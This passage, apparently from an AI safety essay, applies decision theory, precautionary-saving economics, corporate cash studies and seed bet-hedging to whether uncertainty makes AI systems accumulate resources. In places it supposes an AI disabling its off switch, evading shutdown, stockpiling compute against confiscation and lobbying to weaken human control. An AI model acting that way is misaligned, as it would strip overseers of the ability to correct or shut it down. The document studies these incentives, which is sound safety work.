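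All these results also assume that the AI is trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting an AI to do this a difficult open problem. An AI that is unsure whether its job is to make paperclips or staples, but doesn't think the answer depends on what people want, has no reason to ask them. Some newer proposals therefore don't rely on uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety values above the task, and Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no gain on the task could justify evading it. This removes the AI's reason to weigh its judgement against the person's, but developers still have to get the AI to adopt the ranking.

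### Keeping options open for other people

Developers can also use flexibility as a safety measure, by penalizing an AI for destroying options that people may want later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could then achieve each auxiliary goal, and compares this with doing nothing. The penalty is

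Σ |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|,

where Q is the most reward the agent could collect on an auxiliary goal afterwards, and the sum runs over all those goals. The agent subtracts a scaled version of the penalty from its reward for the main task.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Smashing a vase that matters for one of them might lower that score to 4, for a penalty of 6. Acquiring more computers might raise all three scores to 12, which also gives a penalty of 6. The method penalizes gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes shutdown also gains ability, and its designers could no longer correct it. The agent therefore loses reward for enlarging its own menu, the reverse of Kreps's preference for flexibility, and this preserves its designers' option to give it a better goal later.

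In small grid puzzles, five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects. But an agent using the simplest version of the method still disabled its off switch. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. If staying on is the only auxiliary goal and each step counts for 99.6% as much as the one before, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with being shut down would give 250. Turner and colleagues propose that the agent look several steps ahead to correct this.

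In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else. They give the agent extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, so it avoids breaking a vase that it might later need to fill with flowers. But the simplest form of this reward also gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is eating it. Taking the food keeps the agent's options open, because it doesn't know its future tasks and one of them might require the food.

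To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent only for tasks that would still be possible if it had done nothing. If the agent had done nothing, the person would have eaten the food, so saving it earns the agent nothing. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere, but only in a world without chance events.

Both methods depend on what "doing nothing" means. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing from that step onward, because otherwise a robot might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then destroy the vase to restore the original course of events. Krakovna and colleagues compare with doing nothing from the start, because under a step-by-step comparison, an agent that has opened a door has no reason to close it, even if wind through the open door will knock over a vase inside.

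Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make people's options the AI's main objective. Their measure of power covers many possible human goals and gives extra weight to people who have little power. But such an AI might collect resources for itself to expand people's options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) calls it debatable whether a power-seeking AI is a problem if people gain power along with it. It would certainly be a problem if the AI had measured people's power wrongly, because by then it might be too strong for them to correct.

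## Robust and adaptive strategies when probabilities are unknown

The robot in the off-switch game knew that its action had a 60% chance of being good. An AI that plans decades ahead may have no such figure for the things it cares about most. People who plan reservoirs and sea walls have the same problem and have developed ways to choose a strategy without first agreeing on probabilities. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes one of these methods as "aimed not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

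### When expected utility gives no clear answer

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls uncertainty "deep" when analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the world works, how probable the possible futures are, or how good each outcome would be. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Channel Tunnel. Most forecasts of passenger numbers left out budget airlines and the ferry companies' price cuts, and twenty years after opening, the tunnel still carried fewer people than forecast. Better probabilities would not have helped much, because the models lacked some of the most important competitors.

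Suppose an AI can either buy a large stake in an industry and never sell it, buy a modest stake and expand it only if certain signals appear, or buy nothing. In future A the industry thrives, in B it does fairly well, and in C governments confiscate most of it. The table shows the payoff of each option in each future, with the regret in brackets. Regret is how far a payoff falls short of the best available in that future.

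| Strategy | Future A | Future B | Future C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fixed stake | 10 (0) | 4 (1) | −12 (13) | 13 |
| Modest stake, expanded on signals | 7 (3) | 5 (0) | −1 (2) | 3 |
| No stake | 1 (9) | 1 (4) | 1 (0) | 9 |

If A has a probability of 0.8 and B and C have 0.1 each, the large stake has an expected value of 7.2, the modest stake 6 and no stake 1. If the three futures are equally likely, the modest stake is the best, at about 3.7, and the large one is the worst, at about 0.7. When B and C are equally likely, the large stake has the highest expected value only if the probability of A is more than two thirds. So if an AI's evidence only narrows the probability of A to between 0.5 and 0.8, maximizing expected value could favor either the modest stake or the large one.

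Minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities, picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the modest stake, with a maximum regret of 3. Maximin, an older and more cautious rule, picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest, which here is to buy nothing.

### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Lempert and his colleagues at the research institute RAND developed robust decision making around 2000. They first list the uncertainties that the planners can't control, the actions open to them, the measures of success and the possible relationships among these. A computer then simulates each strategy in hundreds to millions of futures. The analysts look for the conditions under which a strategy fails, revise it and run the simulations again. They want a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it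 is the best in none of them.

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Their study, published in 2012, combined records and projections of the river's flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. For each one, a model tracked 12 reservoirs month by month until 2060. One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the states along the lower river would be at risk if the average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

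The analysts tested four lists of remedies, such as desalination, reuse of waste water and conservation on farms. In each simulated year, the program began the next remedy on a list only if the levels of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years had dropped below set thresholds. In futures where the supply declined, the two most effective lists cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A list that gave more weight to the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion, but did less to protect Lake Mead.

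Strategies without such triggers did badly at one extreme or the other. Carrying on as before caused the most regret in dry futures, and adopting every remedy at once caused the most in wet ones. The strategies with triggers did better over the whole range of futures, although some still invested too little in the driest ones. The states went ahead with the remedies with the least regret.

### Adaptive pathways

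Haasnoot and colleagues set out a related method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, then ask when those conditions might arrive. For example, one dike may protect a town until the sea has risen by one metre, and another until it has risen by two. Planners can know this without knowing whether the sea will reach those levels in 2070 or 2150.

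They then join measures into sequences and drop any sequence in which an early measure would block a later one. The finished plan has a few first steps, cheap preparations that keep the better later measures possible, and a list of signs to watch. A follow-up to the Colorado study produced such a plan. On one route, the states would find another 2.1 million acre-feet of water a year by 2030. If the evidence by then pointed to a severe decline, they would raise this to more than 3.6 million over the next decade.

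A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Extreme floods and droughts are usually poor signs, because they are too rare to reveal a trend quickly. In one simulated future from the Colorado follow-up, the water supply was going to decline severely, and in 2012 a planner thought there was a 25% chance of this. By 2040 she was sure that the supply was falling, but still not sure that the decline was severe. An AI that waited to learn more before acting would face the same problem, and its warning signs might be harder to read, since people can hide their intentions.

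### How wrong can the best guess be?

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best guess and a result that the decision-maker must achieve. Ben-Haim's chapter in the collection by Marchau and colleagues defines the robustness of a decision as

robustness = max {h : the worst result within distance h of the guess is still acceptable}.

In other words, it is how wrong the guess can be before the decision might fail. The theory doesn't estimate how wrong the guess is likely to be.

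Suppose the AI's best guess is again a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. If the true probability of A is p, the large stake is worth 14p − 4 on average and the modest one 5p + 2. The table shows how far p can fall below 0.8 before each stake's average value drops below a required minimum.

| Required average | Large fixed stake | Modest stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
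| 6 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.01 | Fails even if the guess is right |

Both columns fall as the requirement rises, since an agent that demands more can tolerate less error. The modest stake has a robustness of 0 at a requirement of 6 because the best guess predicts exactly 6, so any error in the wrong direction would leave the agent short of the requirement.

The ranking also changes with how much the AI needs. An AI that needs an average of 5 should prefer the modest stake, but one that needs 6 should prefer the large one. As with Tarsney's agents that are easy or hard to please, the more demanding AI has more reason to be bold. Ben-Haim has a companion measure for agents that hope for a windfall, which is the smallest error in the guess that would make a windfall possible. If an average of 8 would be a windfall, the large stake could provide it if the guess were wrong by only 0.06 in the AI's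 favour, while the modest stake never could.

### What the methods recommend to an AI

With the payoffs above, the best strategy under the regret rule is to acquire something modest now and expand only when the evidence supports it. Buying nothing has a largest regret of 9, so an AI that avoids every commitment may also be making a bad mistake. Ben-Haim's chapter lists redundancy and flexibility among five rough signs of robustness for decisions that nobody can quantify. This supports premise 2, that poor foresight makes adaptable assets more valuable, without requiring the AI to have any probabilities.

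An older measure expresses the same idea as a fraction. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a 1972 measure by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta that scores a first decision by the share of acceptable long-term plans it leaves available. If an AI has eight acceptable plans and its first step rules out two of them, that step scores 0.75. The score resembles the counts of reachable outcomes in the power-seeking theorems, but the agent itself uses this score to decide what to do. The score helps only if the agent can later tell which of the remaining plans to follow.

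Redundancy can also prevent or delay action when it is needed. Ben-Haim's chapter gives the example of nuclear weapons, where extra locks make an accidental explosion less likely but a failure in wartime more likely. An AI that required agreement from several copies of itself before acting would be safer from errors but slower to respond to a signal.

These methods recommend small steps, but such steps can still be harmful. Robust decision making includes hedges against a bad future and "shaping actions" that make it less likely. For example, a water agency might make shortages less likely by persuading households to use less water. An AI that feared confiscation might lobby against the law that would permit it, which could reduce human control without any large or irreversible step.

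The methods also assume that someone consults the people affected. Lempert and colleagues judge a strategy by the values of all the parties to a decision, and Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends that the public and experts deliberate together. An AI could use the same calculations but measure success only by its own goal, and a strategy with low regret by that measure might be very bad for people.

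### Objections to choosing without probabilities

The rule's most serious weakness is that its answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose we add a fourth future to the regret table, in which people shut down any AI that owns part of an industry. If both stakes yield −12 there and no stake yields 1, the largest regrets become 13 for the large stake, 13 for the modest one and 9 for no stake, so the rule now selects no stake. If the fourth future is instead a bonanza in which the large stake yields 40, the modest one 7 and no stake 1, the largest regrets become 13, 33 and 39, and the rule selects the large stake, however improbable the bonanza is.

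Contrary to a common complaint, minimax regret isn't always cautious, because it treats a missed fortune the same as a loss. If an AI can imagine a future in which control of the world would be extremely valuable to it, that one future could outweigh all the others. To prevent this, the AI would have to dismiss some futures as too unlikely to consider, which is already a rough judgement of probability.

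Defenders of robust decision making reply that analysts search for futures in which the chosen strategy would fail, then revise the strategy or their original list of futures. This improves on planning for two or three scenarios, but the search covers only futures that the model can represent. Ten years after the Colorado study, *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) described the continuing drought there as unexpectedly severe and long.

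Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether these methods use probabilities after all. Starr's rule, one inspiration for robust decision making, picks the strategy that is best under the largest share of all possible ways of assigning probabilities to the futures. With the original three futures, the modest stake is best under about 76% of the assignments, the large stake under 16% and no stake under 8%. But choosing the modest stake because of these shares gives every assignment equal weight, which is itself a probability judgement. Rosenhead's fraction similarly treats all the acceptable plans as equally likely to be the right one. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that Starr's rule is meant to find the best strategy, so a concern for robustness doesn't by itself explain why an agent should settle for results that are good enough.

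It is fairer to call maximin too cautious, since it would have the AI buy nothing because of future C, however unlikely C is. Ben-Haim makes the same complaint, and adds that the worst case is usually rare and therefore poorly understood. He claims that info-gap theory avoids the problem because it requires only a worst *tolerable* result, which a decision-maker can often name without knowing the worst *possible* one. Ben-Haim (2012) also argues that robust decisions are sometimes good bets by ordinary standards of probability.

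The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory is not new. *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis* (Sniedovich, 2011) shows that the theory's robustness model is a form of maximin, since it uses the worst result within each distance of the initial guess. Ben-Haim replies that the two approaches require different judgements in advance and can lead to different choices. Both may be right, because info-gap theory could be a special case of maximin and still be useful.

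Sniedovich's other objection is stronger. Info-gap analysis works outward from the best guess and stops at the first failure, so it ignores everything beyond that point. Suppose the guess is again 0.8. One strategy succeeds whenever the true probability is above 0.6 and fails below that. Another fails only between 0.65 and 0.7. The first has an info-gap robustness of 0.2 and the second 0.1, although the second succeeds over 95% of the range. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) graphs a similar case, and Sniedovich concludes that the theory is thoroughly unsuitable for severe uncertainty. He is right about cases in which the guess is little better than arbitrary, and an AI's guess about politics in fifty years would probably be one of them. Its guess about next year's electricity prices might be good enough for info-gap analysis to help.

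### Minimax regret in the training of AI agents

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies minimax regret to AI agents for a different purpose: to stop them from learning the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. In the paper's example, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

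Ordinary training rewards good average performance. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the mazes and a perfect run scores 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and training that tolerates a shortfall of that size may never correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rarer than the tolerated shortfall. Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, so it keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that any agent whose largest regret is within 0.01 of the minimum will score within 0.01 of the best possible on every mixture of mazes. In their small grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were better than standard training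 at preventing agents from learning the wrong goal, though not in every case.

The proofs assume that developers can produce the revealing mazes and reward the agent correctly in them. The main result also assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, so it can do the best thing in each one without hedging. An AI planning for an unknown future is more like an agent that can't see which maze it is in, for which every route has some regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the result to agents with only partial information, but the guarantee is weaker because it has to allow for the regret that no single policy could avoid.

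## Precautionary saving by households and cash holding by firms

Households and companies often plan with poor forecasts, so their reserves can be used to test whether agents accumulate more when they can't predict the future. Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because their future income is uncertain. These savings are a buffer that can help even if the saver has no important decisions left to make. But in theory some agents who dislike risk save nothing extra, and the evidence suggests that the effect is smaller than economists once thought.

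### Why disliking risk is not enough

Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, was the first to work out when a more variable income leads to more saving. Suppose a woman earns 100 today, cares equally about today and tomorrow, and earns no interest on savings. Her utility from spending c is the logarithm of c, so her marginal utility, the value of one more unit of spending, is 1/c. If she is certain to earn 100 tomorrow and spends all her income each day, her marginal utility will be 0.01 on both days, so she has no reason to save.

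Now suppose she will earn either 150 or 50 tomorrow, with equal probability. If she saves nothing, her marginal utility tomorrow will be 1/150 or 1/50, which averages 0.0133. A unit of spending is then worth a third more tomorrow than today, so she moves some spending to tomorrow. She saves the amount s at which the two are equal:

1/(100 − s) = ½ × [1/(150 + s) + 1/(50 + s)].

The solution is about 11.2.

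If her utility is instead 400c − c², her marginal utility is 400 − 2c, which falls in a straight line as she spends more. It is 100 if she earns 150 and 300 if she earns 50. The average is 200, the same as when she spends 100 for certain, so she saves nothing. Yet she dislikes the gamble almost as much as before. The table compares four people who all dislike risk. The middle column shows how much of tomorrow's average income each would give up to avoid the gamble if saving were impossible.

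| Marginal utility | Would give up to avoid the gamble | Saves because of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1/c³ | 33 | 17 |
| 1/c | 13 | 11 |
| 400 − 2c | 12 | 0 |
| 40,000 − c² | 8 | −6 (borrows) |

The first two people save because their marginal utility is convex, which means that a loss raises it by more than an equal gain lowers it. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, named this property prudence. Risk aversion is how much someone dislikes uncertainty, while prudence is how strongly they prepare for it. If v is the utility of later spending, he measures them by

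risk aversion = −v″/v′ and prudence = −v‴/v″,

where each dash stands for one round of differentiation. For the woman with logarithmic utility, an extra 12 tomorrow, whatever happens, would make up for having to face the gamble. But she would need an extra 21 before she went back to spending 100 today. Kimball proves that prudence exceeds risk aversion in this way for anyone whose risk aversion falls as they get richer, as most economists assume it does.

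An AI that values every paperclip equally, and can always turn a dollar into the same number of them, has constant marginal utility of money. It is neither risk-averse nor prudent, so an uncertain income gives it no precautionary reason to save. It might still save to stay in operation. If it will earn $150 or $50 tomorrow and must pay a $60 electricity bill to keep running, it should save $10, provided it has enough to gain from running later. Saving more than $10 would not help it keep running.

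Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, argue that people without prudence will still save against a risk that has no upside, such as unemployment or illness. In their example, someone with linear marginal utility, and therefore no prudence, earns 20 today and has an even chance of earning 20 or nothing tomorrow. She saves 5. But she would also save 5 if she were certain to earn 10 tomorrow, so she saves because her expected income is lower, not because it is uncertain. An AI that expects people to restrict its income may save for the same reason, however well it can predict the restrictions.

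### When the savings themselves are at risk

The economist Alfred Marshall thought insecurity made people save less. He wrote that in earlier times, peasants who saw stronger men take a neighbour's savings learned to enjoy what they had while they could. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, reconciles this with precautionary saving by separating two risks. Savings are the safe part of a worker's future resources when her future wages are uncertain, but if someone may steal her savings, she puts more at risk by saving more.

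Suppose a man has 100, will earn nothing later, and expects his savings either to grow by half or to shrink by half, with equal probability. If his marginal utility from consuming c is 1/c, he saves 50, as he would without the risk. If it is 1/c³, he saves about 57, because he worries about having very little later. If it falls more slowly, as 1/√c, he saves about 48, because the risk makes saving less attractive. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* concludes that theory alone can't settle which of the two effects is larger.

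An AI that fears people will confiscate its computers is like Marshall's peasant. Uncertainty about its income may give it a reason to stockpile, but uncertainty about whether it can keep the stockpile may cancel that reason. It is worse off than the saver in Sandmo's model if a larger stockpile is more likely to provoke confiscation.

Janiak and Rojas King (2024) show in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?* that even a prudent person may not save more when future prices are uncertain. With logarithmic utility, people spend a constant fraction of their wealth whatever they expect prices to do. An AI with such a utility function wouldn't save more just because it couldn't predict the price of computing.

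### Savers who stop at a target

In the two-day example, the saver puts money aside only once. Over a lifetime, most people don't go on saving indefinitely, though prudence alone might lead them to. *The Buffer-Stock Theory of Saving* (Carroll, 1992) explains this by adding impatience. Its consumers would borrow against their future income to spend more now if that income were certain. When they have little wealth, fear of a bad year makes them save. As their wealth grows, the fear fades and impatience makes them want to spend. Their target is the level of wealth at which the two motives balance.

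Carroll based the size of the risk on ten years of income records for 1,238 American households. In 81 of the 12,380 yearly observations, a household's non-investment income was less than a tenth of its average. He therefore assumed a 0.5% chance each year of earning nothing, along with smaller rises and falls in income. The table shows the target under his main assumptions and when he changes one of them.

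| Assumption | Target wealth, as a share of annual income |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 44% |
| Chance of a year without income: 0.1% | 26% |
| Chance of a year without income: 1% | 56% |
| Low risk aversion (marginal utility 1/c) | 6% |
| High risk aversion (marginal utility 1/c⁵) | 88% |
| Discounts the future by 5% a year instead of 10% | 54% |
| Discounts the future by 15% a year | 38% |

The consumer's attitude to risk makes more difference than a tenfold change in the chance of disaster. If the chance of a year without income doubles from 0.5% to 1%, consumers at first cut their spending sharply and save much more. Their spending then recovers most of the way as their wealth approaches its new target.

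Evidence about windfalls fits this account. Someone who already has enough savings has little reason to keep unexpected money. *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints* (Carroll, 2001) reports that American veterans spent roughly 30% to 50% of an unexpected insurance payment in 1950, whereas models without uncertainty about wages predict 5% or less.

It would be comforting if an AI's accumulation levelled off in the same way, but the target depends on impatience. Carroll's condition for impatience is

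(r − δ)/α < g,

where r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the consumer discounts the future, and g is the expected growth of income. Marginal utility is 1/c^α, so a higher α means more risk aversion. With his main assumptions, the left side is (0% − 10%)/3, or about −3.3%, well below income growth of 2%. An AI that gave future years the same weight as this one would have a δ of zero. If it earned 6% interest and α was 3, the left side would be 2%, so it would be impatient only if it expected its income to grow by more than 2% a year.

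*Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) gives stricter conditions for a target to exist. Without them, a consumer's wealth can grow without limit relative to income. The paper also shows that total wealth can keep pace with total income in a population where some individuals have no target. A stable economy could therefore include a few agents that never stop accumulating wealth, and a very patient AI might be one of them.

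### How much wealth is precautionary

Economists have disagreed widely about how much people save as a precaution against uncertainty. *Earnings Uncertainty and Precautionary Saving* (Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese, 1992) used a 1989 survey that asked Italians how uncertain they were about their earnings. People who were less certain saved more, but this uncertainty explained only a small fraction of saving and wealth. In the United States, *How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (Carroll and Samwick, 1998) estimated that 32% to 50% of the wealth in its sample existed because some households faced more uncertainty than the safest group.

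In *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners*, Hurst, Kennickell and colleagues (2006) traced much of the disagreement to business owners, who have nearly three times as much wealth as other people and face nearly twice as much income risk. They may be wealthy for reasons other than precaution, such as high returns on risky investments or a need to fund their own pensions. Pooling them with everyone else will produce a correlation between risk and wealth, even if neither group saves much because of risk.

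Hurst and colleagues studied 2,144 American households headed by people aged 26 to 50. When they analyzed households with and without businesses together, precautionary saving seemed to account for 47% of wealth. Among households without a business, they found no clear effect, and their estimates were consistent with a share of at most about 12%. The initial estimate for business owners was 33%. It fell to 15% when they excluded business wealth, and to about 8% when they also used food spending to better estimate the owners' long-term income.

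Carroll and Samwick noticed that their effect disappeared without farmers and the self-employed. They wanted to keep these groups in the sample because their highly variable incomes make the effect of risk easier to detect. But Hurst and colleagues have the better case, since the effect also shrinks when business owners are studied separately. Survey evidence also supports them. In a national survey, the amount Americans said they needed for emergencies of any kind came to about 6% of their total assets.

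An AI system may gather resources for reasons other than uncertainty. Business owners have large holdings mostly because their businesses need them, and AI companies have data centres mostly to run AI. Similarly, an AI system that gathered many computers in a risky market might want them for its work, in which case it would have wanted them in a predictable market too. To test premise 2, researchers would have to vary the uncertainty while holding the system's task and expected income fixed.

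### Credit and insurance instead of a hoard

People save less when they have other protection. Suppose an insurer offers the woman with logarithmic utility a guaranteed 90 tomorrow in place of her gamble between 150 and 50. The insurer makes 10 on average, and she is still better off. She now saves 5 instead of 11, so she spends 95 today instead of 89. Kimball proves that, under the usual assumption about risk aversion, anyone who chooses to buy complete insurance will spend more today, even after paying for it.

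Carroll argues that consumers also settle at a lower savings target if a lender relaxes the limits on borrowing. Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes, in *Precautionary Saving and Social Insurance*, find that welfare programmes can discourage saving by poorer households. These programmes reduce the need to save by protecting people from a very low income, and people with savings may not qualify for them.

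An AI might likewise need a smaller reserve if it had a contract for emergency computing power, or if its operators promised to keep a copy of it after a shutdown. Such arrangements would reduce its motive to stockpile even if the future remained just as unpredictable. But an AI that doubted people would honour them would still have reason to build its own reserve, just as a firm has reason to hold cash if its lender might withdraw credit in a crisis, when the firm is most likely to need it.

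### Why companies hold cash

Companies also differ in how easily they can borrow. *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash* (Almeida, Campello and Weisbach, 2004) found that American manufacturers with poor access to outside finance tended to save part of any extra income as cash, while those with good access showed no such pattern. If every company could always borrow on fair terms, few would need a large cash reserve.

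The best-known study of corporate cash, *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (2009) by Bates, Kahle and Stulz, examined listed American industrial companies, leaving out banks and utilities. The average share of a company's assets held in cash, including securities that can be sold quickly, rose from 10.5% in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006. By then, the average company could have paid off all its debts with its cash.

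Bates, Kahle and Stulz related companies' cash holdings to their other characteristics to see what could explain the rise. Cash flows had become riskier, which fits the precautionary explanation. Companies also held smaller inventories, were owed less by customers and spent more on research. Some of the extra cash may have replaced inventory as a buffer, since a company with plenty of stock can keep selling when its suppliers fail. Research also gives a company a reason to hold cash, because unfinished research is poor collateral for a loan. They found no consistent evidence that managers were hoarding cash for their own benefit.

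Taxes are a rival explanation for why companies hold cash. Until the end of 2017, American companies could generally defer US tax on foreign profits by leaving them abroad. Foley, Hartzell and colleagues found in *Why Do Firms Hold So Much Cash?* (2007) that companies facing a larger tax bill for bringing profits home held more cash, mainly in their foreign subsidiaries. In *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (2019), Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen separated the cash companies held at home from the cash they held abroad. They found that precaution explained the domestic cash fairly well, while low foreign taxes better explained the foreign cash. But these taxes can't explain why small companies with no foreign profits hold so much cash.

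Later work suggests that most established companies did not become more cautious. *The Evolution of Corporate Cash* (Graham and Leary, 2018) follows American companies back to 1920 and finds that the rise in average cash holdings since 1980 came from new companies that joined the stock market with large cash balances. *Firm Selection and Corporate Cash Holdings* (Begenau and Palazzo, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. More of the newcomers did intensive research and made little or no profit at first, so they needed cash to survive until their products sold.

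This makes the study by Bates, Kahle and Stulz weaker evidence that rising uncertainty makes a given agent hoard more. The study still supports the more modest claim that agents with risky incomes and poor access to credit hold larger reserves. A new AI system that nobody would lend to might resemble a young drug company in this respect. Companies can also respond to uncertainty by trying to control its source, for example by buying a supplier.

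### Building less while uncertainty is high

Companies may keep more cash in uncertain times, but they tend to build and hire less. Nicholas Bloom's *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009) examines jumps in the volatility of the American stock market, such as those after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Industrial production typically fell by about 1% within a few months of a jump and then recovered.

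Such events are also bad news, so the fall in production doesn't prove that uncertainty caused it. Bloom therefore built a model of many companies that pay a cost whenever they change their workforce or equipment, and raised the uncertainty without making their average prospects worse. The companies stopped hiring and investing for a time, as the theory of irreversible investment predicts. Productivity growth also fell, because more productive companies stopped expanding and less productive ones stopped shrinking.

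The pause in Bloom's model was short. When uncertainty fell, companies made the investments they had put off, and for a while output and employment rose above their usual path. If an AI behaved the same way and kept its money and built nothing for a period, observers could infer little from that about what it would do once its prospects were clearer.

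## Bet-hedging and flexibility in evolution

Natural selection has given many plants and bacteria something like the reserves that people choose to hold in households and companies. Some plants, for example, have seeds that lie in the soil for years. Because these organisms do not make decisions, they provide a separate test of whether unpredictability favours holding something back. It often does, but the organisms that hold back usually give up some growth, and few gain any control over others.

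### Why growth follows the geometric mean

*Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) models an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate or stay dormant. In a simple version, a germinating seed leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and no cue indicates which is coming. All dormant seeds survive until the next year. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, a good year multiplies the population by 1 + 3g and a bad year multiplies it by 1 − g.

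| Fraction that germinates | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 9/10 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Growth multiplies from year to year, so the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, predicts long-run growth poorly. If half the seeds germinate, a good year and a bad year together multiply the population by 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, in either order. Growing by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, every year would have the same effect, and this factor is the geometric mean. Over a long period about half the years are good, so the population grows at close to this rate.

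A plant whose seeds all germinate has the highest average number of descendants, and its line dies out in the first bad year. After 20 years, the average is about a million descendants per original seed, but each seed has only a one-in-a-million chance of leaving a trillion and will almost certainly leave none.

The best fraction is one third, which gives growth of about 1.15 a year. More generally, if good years have probability p, each germinating seed leaves Y seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and dormant seeds all survive, the best fraction is

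p − (1 − p)/(Y − 1),

or zero if this is negative. When Y is very large, the best fraction is close to the probability of a good year.

Variable yields make dormancy worthwhile only if bad years are bad enough. If a germinating seed leaves an average of four seeds in a good year, some seeds should stay dormant only if that average falls below about 0.57 in a bad year. If it falls only to 0.8, every seed should germinate.

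Bet-hedging also requires the seeds to share the same risk. If wind scattered them every year over hundreds of valleys with independent weather, about half the valleys would have a good year. The whole population would then grow at nearly the arithmetic mean rate, and it would do best if every seed germinated.

### Two kinds of bet-hedging, and plasticity

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it raises the geometric mean of a lineage's reproductive success while lowering the arithmetic mean. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes two main kinds. Diversified bet-hedging makes relatives differ so that the same event doesn't affect all of them, as when some of a plant's seeds stay dormant. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows the same low-risk strategy. If all the seeds grew into small, hardy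 plants that left 1.5 seeds in a good year and 0.9 in a bad one, the average would be only 1.2, but the population would grow by a factor of about 1.16 a year, slightly faster than with the best mix of dormant and germinating seeds.

Plasticity is the ability of an organism to change its form or behaviour in response to its surroundings. It requires some information about the conditions to come. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extends Cohen's model to organisms that receive such information. If autumn rain correctly indicates three times in four whether the year will be good, the plant does best when two thirds of its seeds germinate after a good sign and none after a bad one. Its yearly growth factor is then about 1.32, compared with 1.15 without the sign. With a perfect sign, all the seeds would germinate in good years and none in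 bad ones, and the growth factor would be 2.

As in the option-value models, flexibility is more valuable when the uncertainty resolves before the choice. A plant whose cues don't predict the coming year can still hedge, but it can't adapt to that year. Real plants can combine the two strategies. In *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, Gremer, Kimball and Venable examined 12 species whose seeds might time germination to favourable conditions, spread the risk over several years, or do both.

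### Evidence from deserts and the laboratory

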